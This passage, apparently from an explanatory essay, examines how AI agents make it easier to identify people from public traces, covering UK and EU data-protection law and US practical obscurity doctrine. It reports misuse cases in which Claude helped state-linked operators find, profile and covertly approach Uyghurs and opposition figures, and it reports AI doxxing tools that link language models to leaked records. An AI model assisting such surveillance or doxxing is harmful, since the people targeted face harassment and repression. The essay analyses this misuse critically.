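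The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recommends the motivated intruder test, in which an organisation considers whether a reasonably competent person with no prior knowledge of the data could identify somebody in it. This intruder can use the internet, libraries and public records, and can ask people questions, but has no specialist skills such as hacking and doesn't commit crimes. Agents raise the test's standard because they increase what an ordinary determined person can do. An intruder who can't write a matching algorithm can now describe the task in plain English, as Ko and colleagues did when they reran the Netflix attack. An organisation that last ran the test in 2022 would therefore have reason to run it again.

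In September 2025, the EU's highest court clarified in *EDPS v SRB* whose ability to identify a person matters when deciding whether data is personal. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced the names with codes, kept the key, and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that such data isn't automatically personal data for everybody who holds it. For a recipient like Deloitte, it depends on whether the recipient could reasonably identify the people who wrote the comments, including by comparing them with other information. The Board's duty to inform people, however, depended on its own position when it collected the data, and it could identify them.

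The ruling makes the abilities of language models legally important, because the comments were free text. A recipient without the key used to have little means of working out who wrote them. A recipient with an agent may be able to identify some authors from what they wrote, although a short comment on a bank's collapse would often contain too little information.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar approach into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators to reject the change, saying it went beyond the court's ruling and would narrow the GDPR's protection. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU would both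 have to approve it before it became law. If they did, organisations would have more reason to underestimate what they could do with an agent.

In American law, the difficulty of gathering scattered public records is called practical obscurity. In 1989 the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold a person's criminal record from journalists, although the individual entries were public. The court saw a great difference between records scattered across courthouses and police stations and a single computerised summary of them. An agent's dossier closely resembles that summary. But the case was about what the government must release, and the later rulings on long-term tracking that Paleka and colleagues cite limit what the government may do without a warrant, so neither stops a private person from spending $16 on an agent to research a neighbour.

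European law covers many private dossiers, since compiling one usually means processing personal data. But the GDPR won't deter a blackmailer, who is already willing to commit extortion.

### What misuse has come to light

Most of the documented misuse involves governments. Basu describes a China-linked operation that used Claude to search more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels for Uyghurs in Syria whom it could pressure or pay to inform on armed Uyghur groups. Claude then helped an operator who spoke no Arabic approach people covertly and translate their replies. This is the clearest case of an AI system helping someone find people in scattered messages and then act on the result.

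A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a surveillance system that covered 25 million phones and could produce a dossier on any phone number without a warrant. The system worked from intercepted calls and texts, so it is weak evidence about what agents can do with public traces. Claude saved the consultant engineering work, but the data came from access that only a state or a phone company has. Iran-linked operations also used Claude for domestic surveillance and to target opposition figures and minorities.

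Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, sees the main change as economic. In Antipov's summary of his view, one operator can now do work that used to require many specialists. The governments involved didn't need Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic measures uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, which is close to the distinction between time and money above. But its evidence comes from watching customers use its product, without a comparison group, and it chose the cases for being notable rather than typical.

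In October 2026, three researchers from Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital surveillance, analysed Anthropic's report in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies*. They urged AI companies to do more about disclosure and notification, detection and refusal, and preserving evidence. All the cases they discuss come from Anthropic's report, so their commentary adds no independent evidence that the operations harmed people.

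Evidence about private attackers comes mainly from the research group Open Measures. In an August 2026 article, Antipov reports that the group found discussions of at least three AI doxxing tools on a far-right imageboard, all of which had appeared since October 2025. Doxxing means publishing someone's private details, usually to encourage harassment. The researchers also found mentions of the tools on another forum and on Discord. The tools connect existing language models to databases of leaked records, and one tool's creator advertised it as fully autonomous.

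They also found finished reports on at least four private individuals, so people had used the tools on real targets. Members of the imageboard warned each other that the models mixed people up and invented details. But members were already coordinating harassment by hand, and nobody has shown that they would have left these four people alone without the tools.

The record from 2025 and 2026 provides much better evidence that new tools exist than that they have led to new victims. At least some people were approached, profiled or, in the Hampshire case, wrongly named. But none of these reports documents a case in which an agent identified the owner of a pseudonymous account from its posts and that person was then harmed. The government cases mostly concern groups those governments were already pursuing, and the forum tools usually start from a name.

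That gap is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Someone whose employer receives an anonymous email about their old forum posts cannot tell whether a language-model agent, a colleague or a patient stranger made the connection. Model providers see only their own customers' activity, and journalists and threat analysts are least likely to look into the smallest attacks, against people who were never worth an investigator's fee.
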